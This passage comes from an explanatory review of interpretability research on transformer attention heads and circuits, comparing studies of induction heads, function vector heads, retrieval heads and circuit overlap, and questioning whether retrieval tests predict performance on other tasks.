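Anything else the models learned while induction heads were forming would also coincide with the improvement in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture in a way that affected whether and when induction heads could form, and the improvement changed accordingly. This makes it unlikely that in-context learning simply improves after a certain amount of training. However, the new architecture may also have made other mechanisms easier to learn, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the heads.

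They also removed induction heads from small models, which greatly reduced in-context learning. The table shows how they rated their own evidence.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models with attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
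| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence is thus weakest for the models people use. Olsson and colleagues also had to broaden their account of what the heads do in large models, because literal copying could hardly explain most in-context learning. They suggested that the heads also complete patterns when the earlier text is only similar to the current text, and gave examples of heads that copy random tokens and seem to do more abstract things as well.

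### Heads that carry a task

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested a rival explanation of few-shot learning in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In few-shot learning, a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For instance, a prompt might list ten words with their opposites, such as "hot: cold" and "early: late", and then give "wide:" for the model to complete. The rival explanation is that few-shot learning depends on function vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task, here "give the opposite".

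To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt first averaged each head's output over 100 prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "late" and the examples no longer showed the task. Finally, they ran the model on the shuffled prompts with the head's average output inserted:

function vector score = P(right answer, average output inserted) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt alone)

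They averaged this score over many tasks. For induction heads, they used the usual test of attention on repeated random tokens.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function vector score, and the overlap in the others was only 5% to 15%. But in four of the models, 2% comes to three heads or fewer, so a lack of overlap there is weak evidence that the two kinds of head are distinct. The two scores were also related. In most models, a typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high for function vector score.

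Yin and Steinhardt then replaced the outputs of up to 20% of heads with their averages and tested the models on 19 tasks kept out of the scoring. Removing function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads.

But some of the removed induction heads were also strong function vector heads. When they repeated the experiment and spared heads in the top 2% of the other type, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still did serious harm. Earlier ablation studies may therefore have credited induction heads with the effect of a few heads that belonged to both types. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

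The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected function vector heads by their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, but selected induction heads only by where they attend on random tokens. The final test used different tasks, which reduces this advantage, but it kept the few-shot format. The stronger part of their case is that removing the other induction heads had so little effect, and the difference in selection doesn't explain that result.

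### Two measures with the same name

Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, whereas Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured few-shot accuracy. Researchers call both "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues described both meanings of the term and chose theirs because it was more general, but acknowledged that it does not isolate any specific behaviour.

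An induction head can lower the loss late in a text without helping the model answer the prompt with opposites. Suppose a news article introduces someone with a long, unusual surname that the model splits into five tokens. When the name appears again later in the article, the head can supply the last four tokens, which lowers the loss there. In the prompt with opposites, the answer "narrow" has not appeared before, so the head cannot copy it.

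Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads hurt the prediction of late tokens more than ablating function vector heads did, while ablating function vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more. This is close to a double dissociation, although the difference on late tokens shrank as the models got larger.

Both papers can therefore be largely right about what they measured. Some disagreement remains, because Olsson and colleagues expected their account to extend to few-shot learning and to large models. Yin and Steinhardt suggest calling the older measure "token-loss difference" to prevent confusion. Without such a distinction, someone could defend a copying test as a measure of learning from examples by citing evidence that induction heads lower the loss on late tokens.

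### How the two kinds of head develop

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads at eight checkpoints in seven models from the Pythia family. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Heads that ended up as induction heads had low function vector scores throughout.

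One explanation is that induction is a stepping stone. Models learn this simple mechanism first, and some of the heads then develop a more useful one. This doesn't account for function vector heads that never had high induction scores. The other explanation is that these heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. But removing function vector heads with low induction scores still harmed the model's performance a lot, which is evidence against this explanation.

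Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function vector heads did. Timing alone would therefore suggest that induction heads drive few-shot learning, although they contribute little to it in the larger finished models. The timing may be a coincidence, or induction heads may drive few-shot learning at first and function vector heads may take over later. Removing induction heads at an early checkpoint could help settle this. So could preventing them from forming, which Yin and Steinhardt propose as future work.

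### Training on extra copying

If copying heads drive in-context learning, giving a model more practice at copying might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by training models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters from scratch. They used four kinds of training text:

- natural text only
- natural text with forward copies, in which 20 random tokens appear twice in the same order
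- natural text with backward copies, in which the second appearance is in reverse order
- natural text with a random mixture of forward and backward copies

At the start of training, a copying snippet came before about half of the natural texts. This share fell steadily to zero by the end. Sabry and Belz matched compute by training all models of a given size for the same number of steps on sequences of the same length, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

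At each model size, average scores on 14 standard benchmarks differed by at most 1.1 points across the four kinds of training. Sabry and Belz call the snippets "largely performance-neutral", but the models were probably too weak to show a difference. The largest model trained on natural text scored 27.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 1.7% on GSM8K.

The four kinds of training differed more on 19 simple few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

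| Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 5.3 | 9.6 | 20.0 |
| With forward copies | 4.1 | 7.8 | 15.2 |
| With backward copies | 3.8 | 8.4 | 14.7 |
| With both | 5.2 | 10.4 | 14.9 |

Extra copying did not reliably help at any size, and at 1B scores were clearly lower with it. This drop may have little to do with induction heads, because backward copies lowered the score as much as forward copies, even though they don't train what induction heads do. All the models trained with snippets were also worse at predicting natural text. At 1B, their perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) was 14.9, compared with 14.1 without snippets. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that having less natural text in training may explain some of the difference. They could check this by training another model with snippets of random tokens that never repeat.

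It is also unclear how much the snippets increased copying. At the two smaller sizes, strong induction heads appeared in earlier layers in the snippet-trained models than in the natural-text models. Among the best heads in each layer, Sabry and Belz also counted those with positive copying scores. They found 5 in the best snippet-trained model against 3 in the natural-text model at 0.13B, and 8 against 7 at 0.5B. At 1B, however, the natural-text model had 12 and the snippet-trained model had 6, and the natural-text model was also the better few-shot learner. Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets reliably increase induction activity, but these results support that conclusion for the two smaller sizes at most.

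The snippets with backward copies produced almost no backward-copying heads. The test may have missed some, because it measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token. It would not count a head that attended directly to the token before that copy.

### Dependence on the copying heads

Sabry and Belz distinguish a mechanism that is merely present from one that is "load-bearing", meaning that the model needs it. They zeroed the outputs of the strongest induction heads in every layer (the top 2%, which is one head per layer at these sizes) and compared this with zeroing random heads. Each cell of the next table gives the percentage change in few-shot score without the induction heads, then the change without random heads.

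| Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With forward copies | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With backward copies | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

The models trained on natural text lost the largest share of their score at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text creates a few copying heads that the model depends on, while the snippets create copying heads that can replace each other.

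The evidence for this is fairly weak. At 0.13B, a fall of 22.6% is only about 1.2 points, and the models at this size do not seem to learn from the examples at all, since shuffling the examples' answers did not lower their scores. At 0.5B, the order changes if we subtract the effect of removing random heads. The loss from removing induction heads is then 14.1 percentage points in the model trained on forward copies and 10.4 in the one trained on natural text. At 1B, the natural-text model still has the largest loss after this subtraction, at 15.5 points, compared with 4.7 to 13.6 for the others.

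The result at 1B also seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter little for few-shot accuracy in larger models. But Sabry and Belz did not check whether the heads they removed were also function vector heads. Their few-shot tasks come from the same collection that Yin and Steinhardt used to find function vector heads, so a natural next step would be to repeat the ablation without removing function vector heads.

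### Real and artificial long documents

A similar question arises about retrieval heads when developers train models to handle longer inputs. Long documents with reliable questions and answers are expensive to produce, so developers often use artificial ones. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) asked whether training on artificial documents trains the same heads as training on real ones.

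They extended the input length of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by training only the attention heads further. They used three tasks. In MDQA, one paragraph among many contains the answer. In their version of MuSiQue, the model has to connect three facts from different paragraphs. In SummHay Citation, it has to identify which two of ten documents support a statement, even if the wording differs.

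For each task, Zhao and colleagues made several artificial training sets that differed in how naturally the needle was written and how varied the surrounding text was. The most artificial sets contained no sentences. For MuSiQue, the model had to look up a four-letter code in a table, use the result to find another table, and repeat until it had the answer. The table gives Llama-3-8B's F1 scores on the real tasks.

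| Training data | MDQA | MuSiQue | SummHay Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Codes only | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Most realistic artificial text | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Best artificial text | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Real data | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Training on more realistic text did not always give better results, and on MDQA it left the model worse than no further training. To explain this, Zhao and colleagues examined the model's attention heads, counting every head with a retrieval score above zero as a retrieval head. For SummHay, where the answer is just a document number, they looked instead for heads that pick out the supporting passage.

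After training on real MuSiQue data, which requires connecting facts in ordinary paragraphs, Llama-3-8B had 129 retrieval heads. After training on an artificial task that requires looking up codes in tables, it had 100, and 87% of these were also among the 129. This is some of the best evidence that an artificial test can use the same components as a realistic task.

They also calculated what share of the real-data heads each artificial set had recruited, and compared this with the model's F1 score on the real task. In Llama-3-8B, the rank correlation was 1.00 for SummHay, 0.75 for MuSiQue and 0.22 for MDQA. These figures seem to include the model trained on real data, which recruits all of its own heads by definition. Without it, the numbers in their appendix give about 0.6 for MuSiQue and −0.1 for MDQA, though SummHay stays at 1.00. Each correlation rests on only five to eight training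 sets.

In Mistral-7B, the correlations were 0.82, 0.40 and 0.16. The share of recruited heads is harder to interpret in this model because two of the artificial sets for SummHay produced nearly 500 scoring heads, compared with 91 for real data. A list that long will include most of the right heads largely because of its length.

### The right heads without the right performance

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the heads are necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Masking the top-scoring heads did more harm than masking random ones, which supports the claim that they are necessary. By "not sufficient" they mean that a model can have the right heads and still do badly, not that the task fails when those heads work alone.

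On MuSiQue, knowing which heads a model uses was not enough to tell which model was better. The model trained on codes recruited 67% of the real-data heads and scored 0.32, while the model trained on the best artificial text recruited 66% and scored 0.41.

To see what was missing, Zhao and colleagues recorded the activity of some retrieval heads in the model trained on real data and inserted it into a model trained on artificial data. Patching the heads that both models used for retrieval raised the MDQA score of the model trained on codes from 0.48 to 0.73. Patching random heads gave 0.50, and patching heads that only the real-data model used gave 0.43. Training on codes had apparently brought many of the right heads into use, but they worked less effectively. The researchers suggest that earlier layers may have passed different information to these heads, so the fault need not lie in the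 heads themselves.

The result was less consistent elsewhere. Patching the shared heads gave the best of the three results in 11 of the 17 comparisons in Llama-3-8B. On MuSiQue, it sometimes made the model worse. The shared heads also had higher retrieval scores on average than the heads specific to real data, so patching them may have worked better only because they were stronger.

The heads' scores also depended on the task. For Llama-3-8B, the cosine similarity between the scores on MDQA and MuSiQue was 0.84, where 1 means the same pattern of scores. The scores for finding supporting passages in SummHay had similarities of only 0.15 with MDQA and 0.28 with MuSiQue. The scoring rule was different for SummHay, which may explain part of the gap.

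### Training a model to prefer its intact answers

*From Interpretability to Performance* describes the most direct attempt to improve retrieval heads. The researchers gave a model ordinary chat prompts and collected two answers to each, one from the intact model and one from the model with its retrieval heads masked. They used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the intact model's answers. The prompts averaged only 64 tokens, but the researchers tested the models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens from HELMET, a collection of long-input tasks.

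As a control, they trained other models in the same way with random heads masked. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B at the longest input length.

| HELMET task | Before training | Trained with retrieval heads masked | Trained with random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial recall tests | 95.13 | 95.44 | 96.38 |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 58.58 | 59.71 | 59.29 |
| Citing sources | 3.09 | 5.25 | 3.88 |
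| Re-ranking passages | 13.73 | 18.16 | 10.79 |
| Learning from many examples | 83.80 | 84.92 | 83.52 |
| Questions about long documents | 42.69 | 43.84 | 41.32 |
| Summarising | 27.81 | 33.45 | 34.10 |
| Average | 46.40 | 48.68 | 47.04 |

Summarising improved by nearly six points, but it improved slightly more in the control, where the researchers masked random heads, so retrieval heads probably had nothing to do with that gain. The gain in re-ranking, however, seems to depend on retrieval heads, because masking random heads lowered that score. The gains in citing and re-ranking also appeared when the researchers used a different set of chat prompts, but the small gain on questions about long documents did not.

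Other models benefited less. For Qwen3-8B at the longest inputs, training with random heads masked scored slightly higher than training with retrieval heads masked (45.86 against 45.62). *From Interpretability to Performance* attributes the difference between models to how concentrated retrieval is. When a few heads do most of the retrieving, masking them produces much worse answers, so the model has more to learn from the contrast. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers tested only four models, and their method of scoring heads was not comparable for one of them.

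The researchers also tested tasks that don't need long inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores for mathematics, programming and general knowledge each fell by one to three points. The score on difficult science questions rose from 25% to 33%, but the researchers do not credit the retrieval heads with this, since preference training alone might have caused the rise. So there is no sign that better retrieval heads improve a model's general reasoning.

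After training, the retrieval scores of the masked heads in Llama-3.1-8B had risen by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. This fits the idea that stronger retrieval heads improved citing and re-ranking. But the training could also have changed how the model uses what these heads retrieve, or how it writes its answers. Restoring the masked heads to their original state in the trained model could help separate these explanations by showing whether the gains disappear.

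The artificial recall tests would not have revealed the gains, whatever caused them. The model trained with retrieval heads masked scored slightly below the control on those tests, but more than seven points above it at re-ranking.

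## Comparing the circuits of different tasks

Researchers who study retrieval heads usually choose the heads with one test and then disable or strengthen them during another. A more thorough approach is to work out a circuit for each of two tasks separately and compare the circuits part by part. If the two circuits are nearly the same, a model's score on one task may seem informative about its score on the other.

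### Tracing a circuit back from the answer

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits of different tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 384 attention heads. GPT-2 Medium is far weaker than current models, but researchers still cite the paper as evidence that models reuse circuits.

The first task in the comparison was the indirect-object task, in which the model is given a prompt such as "Matthew and Robert had fun at school. Robert gave a ring to" and has to continue with "Matthew". Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked out a circuit for this task in a smaller model, GPT-2 Small, in 2022.

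In a second prompt, Matthew gives the ring, so the right answer is "Robert". Activation patching between the two prompts can show which heads matter, but it does not separate a head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later heads.

Path patching does. To measure how one head (the sender) affects the answer through a later one (the receiver), Merullo and colleagues run the model four times:

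1. They run it on the first prompt and save the activity of every component.
2. They do the same with the second prompt.
3. They run the second prompt again with the sender's output from the first. They hold the other later heads at the values saved in step 2, so that only the receiver responds to the change, and they save its new output.
4. They run the second prompt once more with only the receiver's new output inserted, and measure how far the prediction moves from "Robert" towards "Matthew".

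They start with the heads that most affect the logits directly, then find the heads that most affect those, and so on back towards the input. They let the feed-forward layers recompute throughout, so a path from one head to another may pass through a feed-forward layer.

The circuit in GPT-2 Medium works in three steps. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. Inhibition heads then write a signal at the final position that lowers the attention the later mover heads give to "Robert". The mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Matthew", and raise its logit. GPT-2 Medium also has a negative mover head, which attends to the second "Robert" and lowers its logit. This head had a larger effect on the answer than any other head.

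### Two tasks that share a copying step

The coloured-objects task looks different. Its prompt contains one solved example, then a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and a question about the pencil's colour. Merullo and colleagues still found a similar series of steps.

| Step | Indirect object | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | "Robert" appears twice | "pencil" appears twice |
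| Steer the copying | Inhibition heads turn attention away from "Robert" | Content-gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about |
| Copy a word | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Mostly the same mover heads copy "blue" |

When the researchers stopped the content-gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what a model would get by picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers made no difference.

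For the comparison, each circuit consisted of the 2% of heads with the largest effects at each stage. The two circuits shared 25 heads. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover head appeared only in the indirect-object circuit, and three content-gatherer heads appeared only in the coloured-objects circuit. The paper reports a 78% overlap, which is the 25 shared heads divided by the 32 heads in at least one circuit. The shared heads make up 86% of the indirect-object circuit and 89% of the coloured-objects circuit. Two random lists of this length would share about two heads.

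Yet the model performs very differently on the two tasks. It preferred the right name to the wrong one in all 1,000 indirect-object prompts, but gave the right colour in only 49.6% of the coloured-objects prompts. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the model chooses between two names in one task and among three colours in the other. But it always answered with one of the three colours in the question, so the copying seems to work, and the errors come from selecting the wrong colour to copy. Someone who used the indirect-object task to measure the ability behind both tasks would give this model a perfect score and miss its weakness.

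Merullo and colleagues then tried to repair the selection. The three inhibition heads were active during the coloured-objects task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes. Adjusting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and adjusting only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

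The higher accuracy is unsurprising, because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The change in the mover heads is more informative. Although the researchers did not adjust these heads, they attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the logits, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. This is fairly good evidence that inhibition heads and mover heads form a unit that can work in more than one task, although the unadjusted model does not use it well in the coloured-objects task.

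### Six tasks in five models

A 78% overlap does not show whether these two tasks have anything special in common, because the shared heads might be ones that GPT-2 Medium needs for nearly everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this possibility on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used largely unrelated tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice task about copying colours, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions.

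Path patching is too slow for a study of this size, so the researchers used two faster methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effect of patching each component, for all components at once. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the top 10% of components as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of those circuits.

They measured two properties. A circuit is consistent if most of each example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does:

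specificity gap = (drop on task A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without another task's circuit)

For example, if performance on addition falls by 60 points when its own circuit is removed and by an average of 58 points when one of the other five is removed, the gap is 2 points.

They did all this twice, once with whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and once with the individual neurons inside the feed-forward blocks.

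| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent, and for most tasks removing them does more harm than removing random components of the same types. But removing another task's circuit does nearly as much harm. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their tasks, but they contain very little of what the model uses on any one example. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they replaced activity with averages instead of zeros.

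This does not refute the comparison in GPT-2 Medium, because Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, which may be more specialised, whereas many of the components here are feed-forward blocks. In the two Gemma models, these blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits found by EAP-IG. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so removing a whole block could easily harm unrelated tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, only three of which were attention heads. One of the three was an attention sink, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. A small gap could also hide some specificity if removing any of the circuits brings accuracy close to zero.

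Two exceptions suggest that specificity depends on the task. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that addition did not share with another task, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Removing the neurons found for the indirect-object task did not affect that task. This may be because the task mostly requires moving a name from one position to another, which attention heads do, and the neuron-level circuits contain no heads.

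### Measuring overlap

Most of these studies measure overlap with the Jaccard index, as Bayram did for retrieval heads. The index is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two circuits have ten heads each and share five, they contain 15 different heads in total, so the index is 5/15, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit is shared. The 78% for GPT-2 Medium is a Jaccard index of 0.78.

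Li and Subramani found that the circuits EAP-IG and RelP produced for the same task had an index of only 0.23, while the circuits EAP-IG produced for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. If the circuits were equally large, the two methods' circuits for one task would have about 37% of their contents in common, and EAP-IG's circuits for the two tasks would have about 72% in common.

A researcher who compares a published circuit for one task with a newly found circuit for another could therefore see a difference that comes entirely from the methods. Using one method for both tasks avoids this problem, but if that method tends to select feed-forward blocks whatever the task, as EAP-IG does in the Gemma models, the circuits of any two tasks will look alike.

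A comparison can also depend on the order in which software lists the heads. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A simple task is to prove "p and q" from proofs of p and of q. A compositional task is to prove "(p and q) or r", which also requires a second rule. They compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a version trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero.

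Sheng and Fu ranked heads by how many of the circuit's connections each one had and compared the top ten in each model. The average index was 0.666, but this is weak evidence that the two models solve the tasks with many of the same heads, because the result depended on how the software broke ties. Many heads had tied scores, and in both models the software took whichever head came first in its list, so it tended to pick the same ones. When they broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores had not changed. They also compared groups of connections and found an index of 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance.

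Low overlap between two different models is unsurprising, so the high figure needed explaining. Counts of connections often produce ties, so a study that uses them to report overlap should state how it broke the ties.

### Different circuits with the same function

Low overlap can also be an artefact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task fixed and varied only the words. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other random words and the first five again. The model had to produce the target, a task that induction heads typically perform. The words came from one of four frequency ranges in the training data, or from a mixture of them.

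They found circuits with ACDC, a method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. Three independent runs for each combination of five models and five kinds of word list produced 75 circuits.

Circuits for words from the same frequency range overlapped slightly more than circuits for words from different ranges. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, the Jaccard index was 0.385 within a range and 0.366 between ranges. This is weak evidence that the model has partly separate mechanisms for rare and common words, because circuits from two runs on the same range differed almost as much as circuits from runs on different ranges.

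Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the extra connections do. They started with the connections that appeared for all five word lists and added those that appeared for only one list, such as the one with rare words. The added connections improved accuracy on the other lists by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, whereas connections that served a special mechanism for rare words, for example, should mainly help with rare words. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to at least three lists were enough to perform practically as well as a full circuit.

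They conclude that the circuits look different but compute the same thing. This may be slightly too strong, because in the largest model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found with more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. They attribute the gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words contain more connections.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and the circuits for these two tasks differed in both structure and function. The lack of a clear difference between rare and common words is therefore unlikely to be a failure of the method.

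Bayat Makou and colleagues also criticise comparisons that count whole heads, including the one in GPT-2 Medium. Keeping a head usually means keeping all its outgoing connections, even those the discovery method rejected. When they started from the connections common to all five lists and kept every outgoing connection of the heads involved, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. A list of heads can therefore look like a complete explanation of a behaviour even when much of the accuracy depends on connections outside the circuit. They also point out that Merullo and colleagues searched for each circuit only once, so nobody knows how much the 78% would vary across repeated searches.

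### Choosing between candidate circuits

When several circuits could explain a behaviour, researchers usually prefer the one with the highest faithfulness score. To compute this score, they replace all activity outside the circuit and measure how closely the model's output probabilities match the intact model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this score selects the better circuit.

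They compared pairs of equally large circuits and checked which circuit in each pair matched the intact model's answers more often on new prompts. The circuits came from four discovery methods and covered four tasks, including the indirect-object task. Depending on the method, the circuit that matched the model less often had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

They also tested small models with a known computation built in, which let them compare the right circuit with altered versions of it. When they replaced the activity outside the circuit with zeros in one such model, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 72% of comparisons, and those circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. When they used activity from other prompts instead, the worse circuit ranked higher in only about 1% of comparisons. Zeros gave worse results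 than activity from other prompts on most tasks, but not all.

Geng and colleagues think the score goes wrong because replacing activity changes the inputs to the remaining components. A circuit may score well because it copes with these unusual inputs rather than because it matches what the model normally does. They tested this explanation by restoring some of the intact model's activity, which reversed 96 of the 100 wrong preferences they had selected.

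Their own standard is imperfect too, because they also replaced activity outside the circuit when they checked the answers. A circuit with better answers may therefore not be closer to the model's normal computation. A score based on probabilities and one based on final answers should also disagree sometimes, because a tiny change in probability can change an answer. Still, the result makes it risky to treat the highest-scoring circuit as the mechanism.

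### Two sets of heads and a needle test

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba, which, unlike a transformer, has no attention. It carries a running state through the text, and a gate determines how strongly each token changes that state. The gates respond unusually strongly to line breaks and to the marker at the start of a text, much like attention sinks in transformers. In Mamba-2, the units that share a gate form a head.

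The researchers selected two sets of heads in Mamba-2. One contained specialists, whose gates respond to the start marker but not to other kinds of token such as line breaks. The other contained the heads most active at the start marker. In the larger model, each set had 254 heads, about 5% of the total, and only 13 heads belonged to both sets (a Jaccard index of 0.03). The table shows how much disabling each set raised the loss, compared with disabling the same number of random heads. A rise of 1 means that the probability the model gives the right token typically falls by a factor of about 2.7.

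| Model and tokens tested | Specialists | Most active heads | Specialists without shared heads | Most active heads without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Someone who had found only one of these sets might have called it the circuit for handling the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang conclude that neither set is the unique location of the effect. The last two columns show that the evidence for this is weaker than the small overlap suggests. Without the shared heads, both sets did more harm than random heads in only one of the four rows. In the other three, one set's effect seems to come from the few heads it shared with the other.

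They also ran a needle test with texts of 1,024 tokens. The intact 2.7B model passed all 30 trials, and with the specialists disabled it passed none. Disabling non-specialist heads with similarly strong gate activity left its performance intact. (A trial counted as a pass if the model gave the right answer's tokens enough probability, so the model did not have to write the answer itself.)

The researchers chose these heads because they respond to the start of a text, which has no obvious connection to finding a needle. Yet by the usual ablation test, they are as necessary for retrieval as any retrieval head. They may only keep the running state usable by later tokens. In a model of the older Mamba-1 type, which has no such heads, disabling either the specialist units or a separate set with strong gate activity also reduced passes from 30 to zero. A total failure on the needle test is therefore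 not enough to identify the components that do the retrieving, at least in models of this type.

### Building blocks or common parts

The circuits for two tasks may overlap because the model has learned a limited number of useful operations, such as copying a selected word, and combines them in different ways. They may also overlap because almost any task requires the shared parts, such as those that first process the words of the prompt.

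The experiments in GPT-2 Medium support the view that mover heads and inhibition heads are building blocks that different tasks reuse, because the researchers used their knowledge of one task's circuit to correctly predict the effect of an intervention in the other. Merullo and colleagues also note that the circuit for a numerical comparison task shares essentially no heads with the indirect-object circuit. These circuits should overlap if every task required the same heads. However, that comparison is for GPT-2 Small, and the circuit found for a task depends on the method used to find it.

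Li and Subramani's results favour the explanation that the circuits have common parts, at least for feed-forward blocks. They object that earlier studies of shared circuits did not rule this explanation out, but accept that reuse may be how models generalise. Both explanations can be right, but for different components. To tell which applies to a particular head, researchers need to test tasks that should not require it, as with reverse inference from brain regions.

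Even a head with a specific role may contribute different things to different tasks. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output promotes words that describe the current task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head promotes words like "cities" when the model has to name a country's capital, and words like "companies" when it has to name a product's maker. This head would count towards the overlap between the two tasks' circuits, even though it passes on different information in each.

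For a single task, Yang and colleagues compared prompts that give an instruction with prompts that give examples. On average, 73% of these heads appeared with both kinds of prompt. This figure depends on a lenient definition, under which a head qualified if one of its top ten words matched a list of descriptions in at least 10% of prompts. They therefore also transferred the heads' average activity into prompts that did not state the task. Activity from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, but activity from a related task did not have the same effect, a difference that the overlap figure alone would not have shown.

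If the building-block explanation is right, a simple test may measure one block well without measuring how the model combines it with others. Sheng and Fu took the model whose weights are mostly zero and removed the components that appeared in the circuit for a compositional proof but not in the circuits for the simple proofs it consists of. The model's accuracy on simple proofs stayed between 99.5% and 100%, but its accuracy on the five compositional tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%.

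## Whether scores on retrieval tests predict scores on other tasks

A needle test could be useful even if nobody knew how models pass it. If models with higher needle scores reliably did better at reviewing contracts, a law firm could use the needle test to choose a model. Checking for this relationship requires scores from many models on both tasks, but no access to their attention heads.

Bean and colleagues describe two kinds of validity: convergent validity, where a test's scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities, and discriminant validity, where they do not correlate with scores on tests of different abilities. If the needle test measures how well models use long documents, its scores should correlate with scores on questions about long reports, and much less with scores on, for example, a test of capital cities.

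Researchers often compare the order in which two tests rank the models, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two tests rank five models identically except that two neighbours swap places, ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90.

A test that nearly every model passes cannot produce a useful ranking. If 18 of 20 models score 100% on a needle-in-a-haystack test, their scores cannot predict how those 18 will rank on another task, and the correlation across all 20 depends mostly on the two models that failed.

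### From one needle to RULER

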